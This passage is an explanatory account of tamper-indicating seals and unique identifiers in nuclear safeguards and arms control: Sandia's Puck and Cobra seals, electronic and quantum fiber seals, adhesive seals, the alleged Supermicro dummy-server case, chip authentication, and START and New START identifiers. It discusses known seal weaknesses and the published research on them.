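Sandia's engineers have worked on seal bodies that make tampering more obvious. They built the Ceramic Seal with Savannah River National Laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories (2016) described it as a small loop seal with a brittle body, a self-securing wire and a handheld reader for on-site checks. The body tends to break into fragments that are hard to put back together. Smartt and Gastelum explain that the body also has conductive layers that register a break and a coating that glows under ultraviolet light, so a repair would have to match the coating as well.

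The Puck, which Sandia developed while the IAEA was designing its own new seal, uses a chemical reaction to reveal tampering. It is a clear disk, 30 millimeters across and 15 high, filled with colored specks of chopped-up water beads. The beads are made of the absorbent polymer used in diapers and soaked in an alkaline solution of L-DOPA, the compound from which the body makes melanin. When oxygen reaches the solution, the L-DOPA molecules link together into a similar dark pigment, and the color does not change back. The shell, 3D-printed in a plastic similar to acrylic, keeps air out, so the inside turns black if somebody drills through it.

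The chopped beads also make each Puck unique, because they settle in a different arrangement every time. Silicone spreads them out and holds them in place once it sets. An inspector can photograph the beads and compare their arrangement later, as with a reflective particle tag. If the colorful disk has turned black, she may be able to see the change without a camera.

The hardest part of the design was getting a wire through an airtight body. The wire enters and leaves through soft, rubbery plugs meant to close around it. Inside, small teeth let it slide forward but not back, as in a cable tie. If someone pulls hard enough, a hollow cone beneath the teeth collapses and lets air in. Smartt and colleagues first planned to hold the wire with adhesive but switched to a mechanical grip because they did not expect adhesive to hold the IAEA's 30 kilograms.

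White and colleagues assembled 83 Pucks in an air-free glovebox for testing. One turned black after leaving the glovebox and four more after the team inserted wires, so about 6 percent failed without any tampering. Most such failures appear within two hours, when an inspector might still be on site to replace the seal. The Pucks survived drops from as high as 3 meters and crushing forces of up to 350 pounds. When the team pulled out the wires, the Pucks turned black as intended.

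The Pucks did less well in heat. The team kept them at temperatures between −30 and +70 °C for up to four days, though the IAEA had asked for a much wider range and a far longer time. Those kept at 55 and 70 °C darkened visibly. They still turned black within an hour or two of being drilled, but the darkening would have made it harder for an inspector to tell an old seal from an attacked one. Ultraviolet light had a similar effect. The team also left eight Pucks for 12 days in a device containing a neutron source. Pucks touching the source went almost completely black, while those 15 to 20 centimeters away looked much like an unexposed one.

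Pucks also darkened at room temperature. To find out why, the team built 85 of them in 17 variants, some with fewer plugs, some with different silicone, and some with clear nail polish over the plugs. Every variant with plugs aged, and some Pucks became dark enough within three or four months to look tampered with. Only the variants without plugs didn't age, and they can't hold a wire. The team suspects that the plug material dries out and becomes porous. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White 2024), the slides for the same conference, lists 14 variants instead of 17 and counts about 20 false positives after 128 days, which is more than a quarter of the Pucks at five per variant. Unless someone finds a better plug, the Puck is unsuitable as a seal that has to hang for a year.

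Darkening can hide an attack as well as cause a false alarm. The Pucks nearest the neutron source were so black that drilling made no visible difference. A host could warm a seal until it darkened, attribute the change to the weather, and then drill it. White suggests that the pattern of aging might serve as an additional identifier because it would be hard to counterfeit. That may be true, but aging would also make the seal look less like its reference photograph.

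The published tests also do not cover an attack in which the host keeps air away from the seal. When the team drilled the Pucks, the color changed because air got in. Sandia assembles Pucks without air, so a host might enclose an installed seal in a bag of nitrogen, open it there, and close the hole before letting the air back. Cody Corbin, a chemist on the team, told Nuclear Engineering International that putting a blackened seal into an oxygen-free environment does not restore its color. That does not rule out the nitrogen attack, which is meant to keep the reaction from starting.

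*Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* (Smartt, 2025) describes a second version that Sandia developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It adds a battery-free surface acoustic wave chip, which turns a radio pulse into a ripple on a crystal and sends back a characteristic echo. An inspector can read the seal's identity from a distance and check that the wire is still continuous. The laboratories designed it for dry storage of spent fuel, where there are many containers and every minute beside them adds to an inspector's radiation dose.

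### The Cobra seal

Long before 2022, inspectors could check one passive seal, the Cobra, on site. It uses a cable of many optical fibers, or cores, in place of the wire. The inspector runs the cable through the hasp and brings both ends into a plastic body. Closing the body pushes a blade into the cable, which severs some cores and damages others at random. The inspector then shines a light into the cable and photographs the far end, where intact cores appear as bright dots and severed ones stay dark. At the next visit, she takes another photograph and compares the two.

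Inspectors use the photograph to check that the seal is the original and that its cable is intact. If the host cuts the cable to open the hasp, it must realign every core when rejoining the ends, because misaligned cores would dim some dots and move others. If the host substitutes a new seal, the blade makes different cuts, which produce a different pattern of dots.

If the cable has 64 cores and the blade severs exactly half of them, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose which 32 go dark, so an accidental match is very unlikely. The real number would be smaller because a blade tends to cut neighboring cores together, though partly cut cores add intermediate levels of brightness. A forger, however, can light up the genuine seal, photograph the dots, and try to darken the same cores in another cable. The picture is flat, so Tolk's rule that anyone can duplicate a two-dimensional pattern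 applies to it. The Cobra's resistance to copying therefore depends on how hard it is to produce a cable that shows the right pattern of light and also passes a physical examination.

Sandia's 2013 slides list reflective particles in the seal body as an improvement under investigation. Smartt and Gastelum show the resulting seal, the Cobra 5, with hematite embedded in its plastic. Cutting or drilling into the body would irreversibly disturb the particles, so the inspector can compare the body as well as the dots from the multicore cable, which protects the loop.

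The IAEA used about 1,200 Cobra seals a year when Sandia compiled its slides and about 2,000 by the time of Fournier's article, typically alongside metal cap seals to improve reliability. With both seals, the inspector gets one result on the spot and another later from the laboratory. A forger also has to solve two unrelated problems, since he can see the Cobra's pattern but not the scratches inside the metal cap. However, a Cobra costs about $100, takes longer to install than a metal seal, and is sensitive to radiation.

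### Seals that log each opening

The electronic optical sealing system is an active seal that sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop at short intervals. If the pulse fails to return, the seal records the time and date, and when the light comes back it records how long the loop was open. It stores this record in an encrypted memory that inspectors can read on site or remotely.

This makes the seal reusable, which suits a container that the operator has to open for legitimate reasons. Suppose the operator declares that he will open a cask at 10:00 a.m. on March 3 to move fuel. If the log shows the loop open from 10:04 to 10:41 that morning, it agrees with the declaration. If it also shows the loop open for 20 minutes at 2:00 a.m. on March 9, the inspector has reason to question the operator. The IAEA links such seals to surveillance cameras, so she can also check the pictures from those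 20 minutes.

The electronic optical seal needs battery power, and its users must trust its electronics. Its predecessor ran for 18 months on two lithium batteries and could store ten fiber events. In 1998 the IAEA asked for a new seal that could store 1,000 time-stamped events, use a loop of up to 100 meters, and run for more than two years on a battery with one reading a day. According to Sandia's slides, the electronic optical seal's battery lasts three years. Such seals can cost a few thousand dollars each.

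The inspector needs to know that the log came from the seal and that nobody has edited it. The electronic optical seal authenticates its data with triple DES, a cipher that uses a secret key shared by the seal and the inspector. A host who extracted the key could forge a log that passes authentication and shows no events. To protect the key, the enclosure has an inner compartment for the security-critical parts and an outer one for the batteries and connectors, so a technician can change a battery without going near the key. Smartt and Gastelum write that Canberra, the manufacturer, also ran optical fiber through the walls to detect drilling. Sandia National Laboratories assessed the system's vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, but that alone does not show how well the seal performed.

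A shared key also lets anyone who can check a message forge one, so the inspector can't give the host the key to verify the log. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the seal signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that can't be used to forge one. The IAEA already preferred such a scheme in its 1998 requirements. It is now replacing the electronic optical seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, whose name suggests that it uses digital signatures. By mid-2025 the new seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, and the IAEA had finished designing a wireless version.

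The IAEA also reported that its electronic seals and other unattended systems exceeded 99.9 percent availability in the year to June 2025. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses, so the figure does not measure resistance to attack. It is evidence against the claim that electronics are too fragile for years of unattended service, at least where they are maintained.

### Imitating the light

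An electronic seal registers that light returns through the fiber, but this does not prove that the light went around the hasp. *A tamper-indicating quantum seal* (Williams, Britt and Humble, 2015), which reports work at Oak Ridge, describes how an intruder could exploit this weakness. The intruder taps the fiber near the transmitter, measures the frequency and timing of the pulses, and injects identical pulses near the receiver. While the receiver detects his pulses, he can open the fiber between those two points. Keeping the pulse sequence secret does not prevent the attack, because the intruder can read the sequence from the light as it passes.

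This attack applies to active seals and not to the Cobra, since no light passes through a Cobra between inspections. Williams and colleagues present it as possible in principle but do not carry it out against an IAEA seal. The intruder would have to cut into the fiber without losing enough pulses to trigger a log entry. In Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging*, Humble nevertheless described copying the laser signal as fairly simple.

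A quantum version of the fiber-optic seal uses pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked more closely than those of any two photons prepared separately. One photon travels through the active fiber, around the container and back. Its partner takes a similar path through a reference fiber that stays inside a protected enclosure. An intruder who intercepts the first photon can't copy it, because quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown state. Any substitute he sends won't be linked to the partner photon in the enclosure.

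To test for the link, the seal sends both photons into a beamsplitter, a partly reflecting mirror with two exits, and measures each one's polarization (the direction in which its light wave vibrates). Over many pairs it estimates

ℰ = P(different polarizations, different exits) − P(different polarizations, same exit).

For the entangled state in normal operation, the polarizations always differ and the photons always take different exits, so ℰ = 1. For two photons that are not entangled, the best an intruder can do follows from

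ℰ = ½ sin 2α sin 2β cos(*A* − *B*),

where α and β describe the two polarizations and *A* and *B* their phases. None of the sines or cosines can exceed 1, so ℰ can't exceed ½. Varying the substitutes from one photon to the next doesn't help him, because an average of numbers no larger than ½ is also no larger than ½. The seal needs no secret for this test. Anyone may know exactly how it works, a feature that *Quantum Security for the Physical Layer* (2014) emphasizes for a related design using photons with entangled frequencies.

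The laboratory prototype had 20 meters of fiber in each path. The measured ℰ was about 0.8, short of 1 mainly because the fibers disturbed the polarization. Each estimate took 10 seconds and had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. Williams and colleagues calculated a more than 99.99 percent chance of detecting false light, with a false alarm probability of one in a billion.

These figures come from a bell-curve model and assume noise at the lower end of the measured range. With a standard deviation of 0.03, a threshold of 0.62 is six standard deviations below normal operation and four above the intruder's best score, which agrees with the published result. With a standard deviation of 0.04, keeping the false alarm rate at one in a billion requires a threshold of 0.56, and the chance of catching an intruder who scores ½ falls to about 93 percent. Sampling for about 18 seconds instead of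 10 should bring the noise back to 0.03.

An intruder might also inject false light for only part of the sampling window. With a threshold of 0.62, he could do so for about 6 of the 10 seconds before the expected average fell below it. Williams and colleagues propose shorter windows or a higher threshold, but either change makes false alarms more likely unless the equipment can detect more photon pairs.

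The intruder could also route the genuine photon around the container through a different piece of fiber. To detect this, the seal uses the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect, in which photons leave a beamsplitter in a correlated way only if they arrive together. In theory, ℰ falls below ½ if the one-way length is off by more than 0.3 millimeters. The prototype's electronic clock ticked every 10 nanoseconds, during which light travels about 2 meters in fiber, so timing the photons with the clock alone would have missed much larger detours.

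That sensitivity also makes the seal react to the weather. Williams and colleagues estimate that if each fiber is a kilometer long and one gets 10 °C warmer than the other, the one-way length changes by about 10 millimeters, more than thirty times the tolerance. They suggest that a moving mirror could compensate for slow drift, but the seal can't distinguish a sudden change in temperature or pressure from an intruder.

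To simulate attacks, the team altered the photons' quantum state with a liquid-crystal plate and moved a mirror to lengthen the path. They did not build an interceptor and try to fool the seal with it. They also considered an intruder who replaces the whole active fiber with an exact replica, and argued that he would have to interrupt the signal while connecting it. If he switched off the power first, the outage would count as a warning, and inspectors would have to check the installation before restarting. The photon source, the detectors and the computer must all sit inside the protected enclosure, so the inspector still has to trust the electronics there. In 2016 Humble said that the system was advancing toward a prototype and that its light source was not available off the shelf. The system is a convincing laboratory defense against one attack on the fiber, but it is far too complex to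 replace a coin-sized seal.

### Joint use

Attaching and removing seals takes up inspectors' time. Under joint use, the IAEA lets a facility's operator do some of this work. Fournier reports that operators and national authorities may attach or detach electronic seals, since the seal's memory records each change and inspectors can compare the record with the declared activities. Current practice lets the operator either apply a seal or remove it, but not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia abstract.

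A cask that travels from one site to another illustrates the reason for the limit. If the inspector attaches the seal, she knows that the loop goes through the cask's closure. The operator can remove it at the other end, and the log will show when. If the operator attaches it, the inspector at the destination can still examine the loop and the cask before anyone opens them, although she needs a camera or another record to know what went in. If the operator does both, she never sees the seal on the cask. He could close the loop on a workbench, leave it there during the journey, and open it at the declared time. The log would be genuine, since the loop did stay closed, but it would contain no evidence about the cask.

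Allowing the operator to attach or remove a seal, but not both, is expensive where sealing happens daily. Sweden plans to put its spent fuel into canisters at an encapsulation plant and ship them to a repository for burial, at about one shipment a day for several decades. Under this limit, the IAEA would need inspectors continuously at one or both sites. It also couldn't correct a mistake later, because nobody can re-verify a canister once it is underground.

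As a remedy, Sandia proposes a seal that an operator could apply, verify and remove with the IAEA's approval. Better cryptography would protect the seal's log, but the operator could still put the loop on the wrong cask, so the IAEA would also need cameras or other sensors that the operator can't mislead. There is still time to develop such a seal for Sweden's encapsulation plant, since the IAEA expected construction to begin only in 2028.

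## Adhesive seals and serial-number labels

A loop seal needs something to pass the loop through, but a server case, shipping box or chip package may have only a seam. An inspector can instead use an adhesive seal, a sticker placed across the seam so that opening it disturbs the sticker. Serial-number labels look similar but only carry a number, and they don't necessarily show whether an item has been opened. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used such labels to present non-working replicas as AI servers.

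### How a sticker shows an opening

An adhesive seal consists of a printed film and a layer of glue. According to *Security Printing and Seals*, makers usually choose a glue stronger than the film, so that the film tears or visibly deforms when someone pulls it off. They may add slots or cross-cuts to help it tear. Other films separate into layers when lifted and leave a pattern, often a repeated word, on the surface beneath.

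This works only while the glue stays stronger than the film. If the film tears at a pull of 10 newtons and the glue releases at 15, anyone who pulls on the sticker tears it. But if heat, cold or a solvent weakens the glue to 5 newtons and leaves the film unharmed, the same sticker comes off whole. The maker has to keep the glue stronger than the film under every condition the host can create, because a single exception is enough for the host to remove the sticker intact. Anderson thinks most products do this rather poorly, and that many seals come off with hand tools and a little patience.

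A seal's effectiveness also depends on the person who applies it. Airport staff have taped Anderson's luggage shut after X-raying it, and about half the time they did it badly. Sometimes the tape missed the fastener or came loose at one end, and sometimes they sealed only one of several compartments.

Poor application also makes later tampering harder to prove. Anderson's local swimming pool issues paper wristbands that are meant to fall apart on removal. He shows one that came off intact but crumpled, and a careless swimmer could have crumpled it just as much by putting it on once. Similarly, an inspector who finds a wrinkled sticker on a server cannot easily tell whether someone tampered with it or applied it badly, unless she knows how it looked when she left.

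The IAEA may have used thousands of adhesive seals a year. Its total for all passive seals was about 30,000 a year around 2006, and Hymel gives annual figures of 18,000 for metal cap seals and 1,200 for Cobra seals. If these figures describe roughly the same period, about 10,000 seals a year were of another kind, and adhesive seals are the only other passive type Hymel lists.

Adhesive seals make the most sense for short absences. An inspector who closes a cabinet in the evening and returns the next morning gives the host one night to work on the glue. Over a year, the host can practice on other samples. Damp, heat and cleaning may also age the sticker until ordinary wear looks like tampering. Hymel notes that passive seals may need forensic examination to determine whether they are intact, which takes away much of the advantage of a cheap sticker.

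### Three levels of inspection

Anderson describes the printing industry's three levels of inspection for banknotes and documents. A primary inspection is a glance by an untrained person, such as a new cashier. A secondary inspection is a field check by a competent and motivated person with some portable equipment. A tertiary inspection takes place in the laboratory of the manufacturer or the issuing bank, with the designers on hand.

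A forger can usually pass a primary inspection, but can hardly ever pass a tertiary one if the product and the inspection process are well designed. The outcome of a secondary inspection, done in the field, is much less certain. Anderson expects a carefully opened and reclosed envelope to pass a primary inspection and probably fail a tertiary one. He thinks it may well pass a secondary one, since envelopes get crumpled in the post anyway. An arms-control inspector with a lamp and a camera is carrying out a secondary inspection. The cost and bulk of her equipment limit what she can detect, and a serious counterfeiter will understand how all of it works.

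Special printing helps less than its makers tend to claim. When British banks put a hologram of Shakespeare on their cards in 1988, staff at the factory told Anderson that a competing security printer had failed to make acceptable copies even with a spare set of the genuine plates. Seven years later he bought a similar hologram in a Singapore flea market. The forgery supports Bauder's principle about patterns made to a specified design.

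Central banks put perhaps twenty unadvertised features into a banknote and reveal them gradually, as forgers learn the earlier ones. Automatic checking undermines this defense, because a thief who takes apart a vending machine learns exactly what it checks. A host who obtained an inspector's seal reader would learn just as much, so a seal's hidden features are likely to stay hidden only as long as the inspector keeps control of the reader.

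### What happens when people attack seals

Roger Johnston's vulnerability assessment teams, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, published much of what outsiders know about defeating seals. Anderson recommends their papers as the essential writing on the subject. He concludes that most commercial seals are relatively easy to defeat, particularly when inspectors are untrained or unmotivated.

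Many of the defeats do not involve the glue. In one class of attack, the adversary obtains genuine blanks, destroys the original seal and applies a fresh one. A box of 100 of the swimming-pool wristbands costs about $8, and anyone can pick up a courier company's tamper-evident envelopes at its depot. Another class relies on the installer, who may accept a bribe to fit the seal so that it never breaks. In a third, the adversary lets the damage show and supplies an innocent explanation, such as a second sticker stating that customs opened the parcel.

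At a symposium on security seals in March 2006, Sonia Trujillo asked 71 tamper-detection experts to examine thirty food and drug products, nine of which she had tampered with using only simple methods. Each expert had to pick exactly three out of ten products as suspect. Anderson reports that they did no better than chance, although most took significantly longer than the four seconds per product that Trujillo had asked for.

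If each group of ten held three tampered products, a person guessing at random would identify 0.9 of them on average, so 71 people would identify about 64 in total. If the experts had averaged 1.1, their total would have been 78, which random guessing would produce only about once in a hundred such experiments. The test was therefore large enough to detect even a modest skill, but the experts showed none. Their general expertise in tampering did not make up for not knowing how these particular packages should look.

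Designers of arms-control seals could reply that Trujillo's study has little to do with their work. Its subjects looked at consumer packaging for a few seconds and had no record of its original condition, whereas a treaty inspector would have a reference reading and a strong reason to look closely.

A reference photograph is important for detecting whether an adhesive seal has been moved or replaced. Suppose the inspector photographs the seal together with the surfaces on both sides of the seam. If the host lifts the sticker and puts it back half a millimeter to the left, every printed line shifts relative to the scratches around it. The inspector might miss this by eye, but she would see it by laying a new photograph over the original. A fresh sticker from the same roll would be just as hard to align, and if the seal also contains a random pattern, the host can't simply substitute another.

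A reference image doesn't help if the change to the seal is too small for the reading device to record, or if the host can damage the seal in a way that looks like wear. Livermore defeated the first reflective particle tag even though its designers intended inspectors to compare it with stored images. Trujillo's result is therefore strong evidence about unaided inspection but very weak evidence about how often attackers would fool an inspector with photographs. To measure that, someone would have to give skilled attackers time with a sealed item, then give inspectors the original photographs without telling them which seals the attackers had touched.

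Such tests also matter in a dispute between the parties. The makers of British electronic curfew tags advertised them as tamper-resistant but, when challenged in court, refused to let the defense test samples. Anderson writes that terrorism suspects went free when the authorities could no longer justify the suspects' control orders. A state accused of breaking a treaty seal would presumably ask to test samples too.

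### The alleged dummy servers

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. The men are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarized the charges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* and stressed that every fact in it is an allegation.

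The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without the required export licenses. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The number of machines is less clear. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds of servers," but the phrase in the Manhattan office's version of his statement is "significant quantities."

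The manufacturer's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased, so they held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would appear to have enough data-center space. They also say one auditor who should have been on site was elsewhere, being entertained at the front company's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

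The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the manufacturer's machines, so that the auditors would have something to count. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men, who allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and apply labels and serial-number stickers, then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes.

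The prosecutors' announcement doesn't make clear where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that workers took them from the real servers, which would make this a case of transfer, or of duplication if the defendants had them printed instead. The announcement describes the staging as an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection but doesn't say whether the inspector was deceived.

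Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. He is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware gave his trial date as November 2, 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported that it had been postponed to March 2027. That report comes from a minor outlet, so the new date needs confirmation from the court. Chang had not appeared in court by November, according to *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

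Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt on those counts, not Liaw's or Chang's, and does not prove every detail in the indictment. In November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) called the alleged conduct a breach of company policies. The company later said a review led by independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme.

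### A number on the wrong object

The alleged method would work against any inspector who only compares stickers with a list. She wants to know whether server 4,172 is in the warehouse, but she learns only that a sticker with that number is there, and a sticker is much easier to keep in place than a server.

Checking more labels would not help. Fetter and Garwin's inspectors had some chance of catching copied serial numbers because two tanks with the same number might turn up at the sites they visited. Here the genuine servers had allegedly gone to China, where no inspector would count them. If every dummy carried a different valid number, reading every label in the warehouse would reveal no duplicates or mismatches.

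An inspector can check that the right chips are present only if she has a list of them, and that list may also be poor. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, has records of cumulative shipments but not of what is currently at each site. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

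In a separate case, prosecutors charged a New York man in December 2025 with hiring workers to replace the labels on real Nvidia chips with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN," according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. An undercover agent watched the relabeling at a New Jersey warehouse. The Supermicro case allegedly involved the reverse, putting real labels on fake servers. Both methods require only the skill to remove and apply stickers.

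A harder-to-copy label would solve only part of the problem. Anderson mentions a Sandia proposal to scatter optical fibers randomly through paper, giving each sheet its own pattern, and to print a digital signature of that pattern on the sheet as a barcode. Nobody could make a second valid label without the signing key. A smuggler could still transfer the original from a real server to a dummy, unless the label breaks on removal and the inspector has a reference photograph of it on the machine. Even then, the host might leave the labeled case in the warehouse and take out the chips.

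### Turning the server on

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the Supermicro case that inspectors should examine labels for tampering, check the credentials of the people they meet, and test whether the equipment works. They report that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Testing would expose an empty replica, because it would not start.

The inspector need not start every machine. If a fraction *f* of the servers are dummies and she picks *n* at random from a large stock, the chance that she finds at least one dummy is

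1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If half the servers are dummies, an inspector who checks five has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If one in ten is a dummy, she needs to check 29 for a 95 percent chance. She must choose the servers herself, because a host who picks them will offer ones that work. The host must also be unable to prepare a few real servers and move them between inspection sites.

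A server that runs may still not contain the declared chip. The host could install an older, unrestricted chip and change the software to display a newer model's name. The inspector can make this harder by having the server run a calculation that only the declared type of chip could finish in, say, one minute. This test works only if the host can't pass the calculation to other machines over a network. It also can't distinguish one H200 from another, so it wouldn't detect that the host had moved the declared chip and replaced it with an undeclared one of the same type.

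Such tests take time because boxed servers need power and cooling first. Avellar and Grunewald already consider on-site inspections too labor-intensive for routine use and suggest reserving them for high-risk exports. Video inspections would cost less but are easier to fake, since the camera may show only a convincing sticker on a replica.

### Asking the chip to identify itself

Cryptography lets an inspector check the identity of an individual chip. As in an electronic seal that uses digital signatures, each chip holds a private key *k*, and the manufacturer publishes or certifies the matching public key *p*. The check then runs as follows:

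1. The inspector generates a new random number *r* and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip uses *k* to compute a digital signature *s* on *r*, and returns it.
3. The inspector uses *p* to check that *s* is a valid signature on *r*.

Only a holder of *k* can produce *s*, so a dummy with the right sticker can't produce it. The host can't replay an old answer either, because the inspector uses a different *r* each time. If *r* has 128 bits and the host has recorded a billion earlier answers, the chance that one of them fits the new *r* is about 3 in 10³⁰.

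Seal designers have used a related idea to check on inspectors. Anderson describes shipping-container seals in which a small processor displays a new number every minute or so. The inspector has to visit each container to bring back its current number. If the seal detects tampering, it erases the key it needs to produce valid numbers. A host may be able to repair the damage that reveals tampering on a printed seal, but to hide tampering with this one he would have to recreate the erased key.

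A valid answer from a chip proves that the private key took part in the exchange, but not that the key is inside the server being inspected. The genuine chip could be in another country and answer over a hidden connection, much as Fetter and Garwin feared a host might reroute signals to a genuine tag. This relay adds a delay that grows with distance. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a chip 2,000 kilometers away takes at least about 20 milliseconds. But if the genuine chip's response time varies by a millisecond, a relay within 100 kilometers could go unnoticed. An inspector on site can try to prevent a relay by disconnecting the server from every network and blocking radio signals.

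The inspector also has to trust that the manufacturer kept each key secret and that the host can't extract it. Anyone who copies the key can make any number of devices that answer correctly, just as a forger with a good printer can make any number of labels. A hair dryer may be enough to move a sticker to a second server, but extracting a well-protected key requires attacking the chip itself.

Avellar and Grunewald would use such answers for routine checks on location. Trusted servers at known places would challenge a chip and measure its response delay, and a suspicious result would prompt a video or on-site inspection. They rate this method's effectiveness as high but acknowledge that it offers little visibility during shipping and storage, before the chips go into use. (They also propose asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice.)

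The alleged dummy servers fell into this gap because they were boxed in a warehouse, where nobody would expect a chip to respond to a challenge. An inspector could close part of the gap by challenging each server before shipment, sealing the case and photographing the seal. At the warehouse, she would compare the seals with her photographs and power up a random sample of the servers. To fool her, the host would need to move or copy the seals without visible damage and also have genuine, working chips in whichever servers she picked.

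## Unique identifiers for missiles and warheads

START inspectors relied on plain numbers that the host country had put on its own missiles, rather than on the reflective particle tag. New START later extended this system to more weapons. Neither treaty provided for identifiers on warheads. For these, engineers at Sandia proposed the Buddy Tag, which stays near the warhead without touching it.

### Mobile missiles under START

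START required identifiers only on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for mobile launchers. Satellites can count silos, but a missile on a truck or train may have moved by the next day. The identifier was a production number of letters and digits, which the host country applied using its own technology, according to the treaty text in the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*.

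Many mobile missiles stay in a launch canister, a tube used for storage, transport and firing. For missiles that existed when the parties signed the treaty, the host numbered only the canister. For newer missiles, the host also numbered the first stage and declared which stage went with which canister. Inspectors usually read the number on the canister, from a spot the host's escort chose. They could read the first-stage number only if it was visible from outside or if the missile was removed from its canister for elimination.

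At factories with permanent monitors, the host country told the monitors the number of each new missile before it left. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, it also had to notify the other side of any change in the data within five days, and to include the missile's number if the change involved a mobile missile. *Administrative Tools*, a US Air Force instruction, explains that the American database also tracked serial numbers that START did not require, and that a central office removed them before sending each notification.

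### Every missile and bomber under New START

START expired in December 2009. New START, which replaced it, required a number on every ICBM, submarine-launched ballistic missile and heavy bomber. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host chose the method and the size of the number but could not change it later. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate.

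The host put a missile's number on its first stage and repeated it on the canister or container. If the missile was in a launcher, the host also put the number on the launcher, because nobody could read the one on the first stage without pulling the missile out. An inspector at a silo therefore read a copy of the number and had to trust that the missile below carried the original.

The two sides kept the numbers in a database, which they updated by exchanging full data every six months and reporting changes within five days. A US Department of Defense copy of the notification form has spaces for the identifiers of the items that changed, their location, the date and the new total. The host also gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory, which helped the other side follow the missile by satellite.

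Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could include deployed weapons, and on those visits inspectors read the unique identifiers of the missiles and bombers they had picked for examination. On all 18 visits, they could read the identifiers of nearly every non-deployed missile at the site when the host had to stop moving items.

The data exchange stopped before the treaty ended. Russia failed to provide its updated data in March 2023, and the United States withheld its own in response (US State Department 2025). That June the United States also stopped sending notifications about missiles and launchers. The two countries had extended New START by five years in February 2021, as the treaty allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, so it expired in February 2026. As of late 2026, its rules on identifiers no longer bind either side.

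### Catching an extra missile with a list

Hill and colleagues note that the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated whole classes of weapons, so any such missile an inspector found was a violation. START only limited the number of missiles, and an inspector at one base couldn't count the missiles at the others.

Unique numbers help inspectors detect undeclared missiles, even though anyone can copy the numbers. Suppose the host declares 100 missiles, 20 at each of five bases, and secretly keeps two more at one of them. An inspector with the list for that base finds 22. If the extra two have no numbers, or numbers that aren't in the database, she has found a violation. If the host copied the numbers from missiles at the same base, she sees each of those numbers twice. If it copied them from missiles at another base, they aren't on her list for this one.

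The database gives every number a location, so the inspector, unlike Fetter and Garwin's tank inspectors, needs to see only one of the two missiles that share a number. The five-day reporting rule weakens this check slightly, because the host can claim that missile 57 arrived yesterday and that the notification is on its way. But the host must then report that missile 57 has left its old base, and must hide the missile that is still there with that number.

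For this to work, the host must declare every number and its location, and both sides must keep the list current. A registry of AI chips would depend on the same upkeep. The host must also stop moving missiles once the other side announces an inspection. Otherwise, it could truck the extra two away before the inspector arrives. An old list is nearly useless. For example, if an inspector had visited in 2026 with data from early 2023, she could not have told a violation from three years of legal movements.

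Even a current list gives no information about a base the host never declared, and it can't show that a canister still contains its original missile. New START's counting rules partly addressed this problem by treating a canister as containing a missile from the time it left the plant where the missile was loaded until the missile was launched or removed. A host therefore couldn't dismiss an extra canister as empty.

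*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure of the verification systems of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, START or New START. This record is encouraging, but it can't include undiscovered violations. Those systems also relied on satellites and on inspectors measuring missiles, so the record doesn't show how much the unique identifiers contributed.

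### Objections to a tag on a warhead

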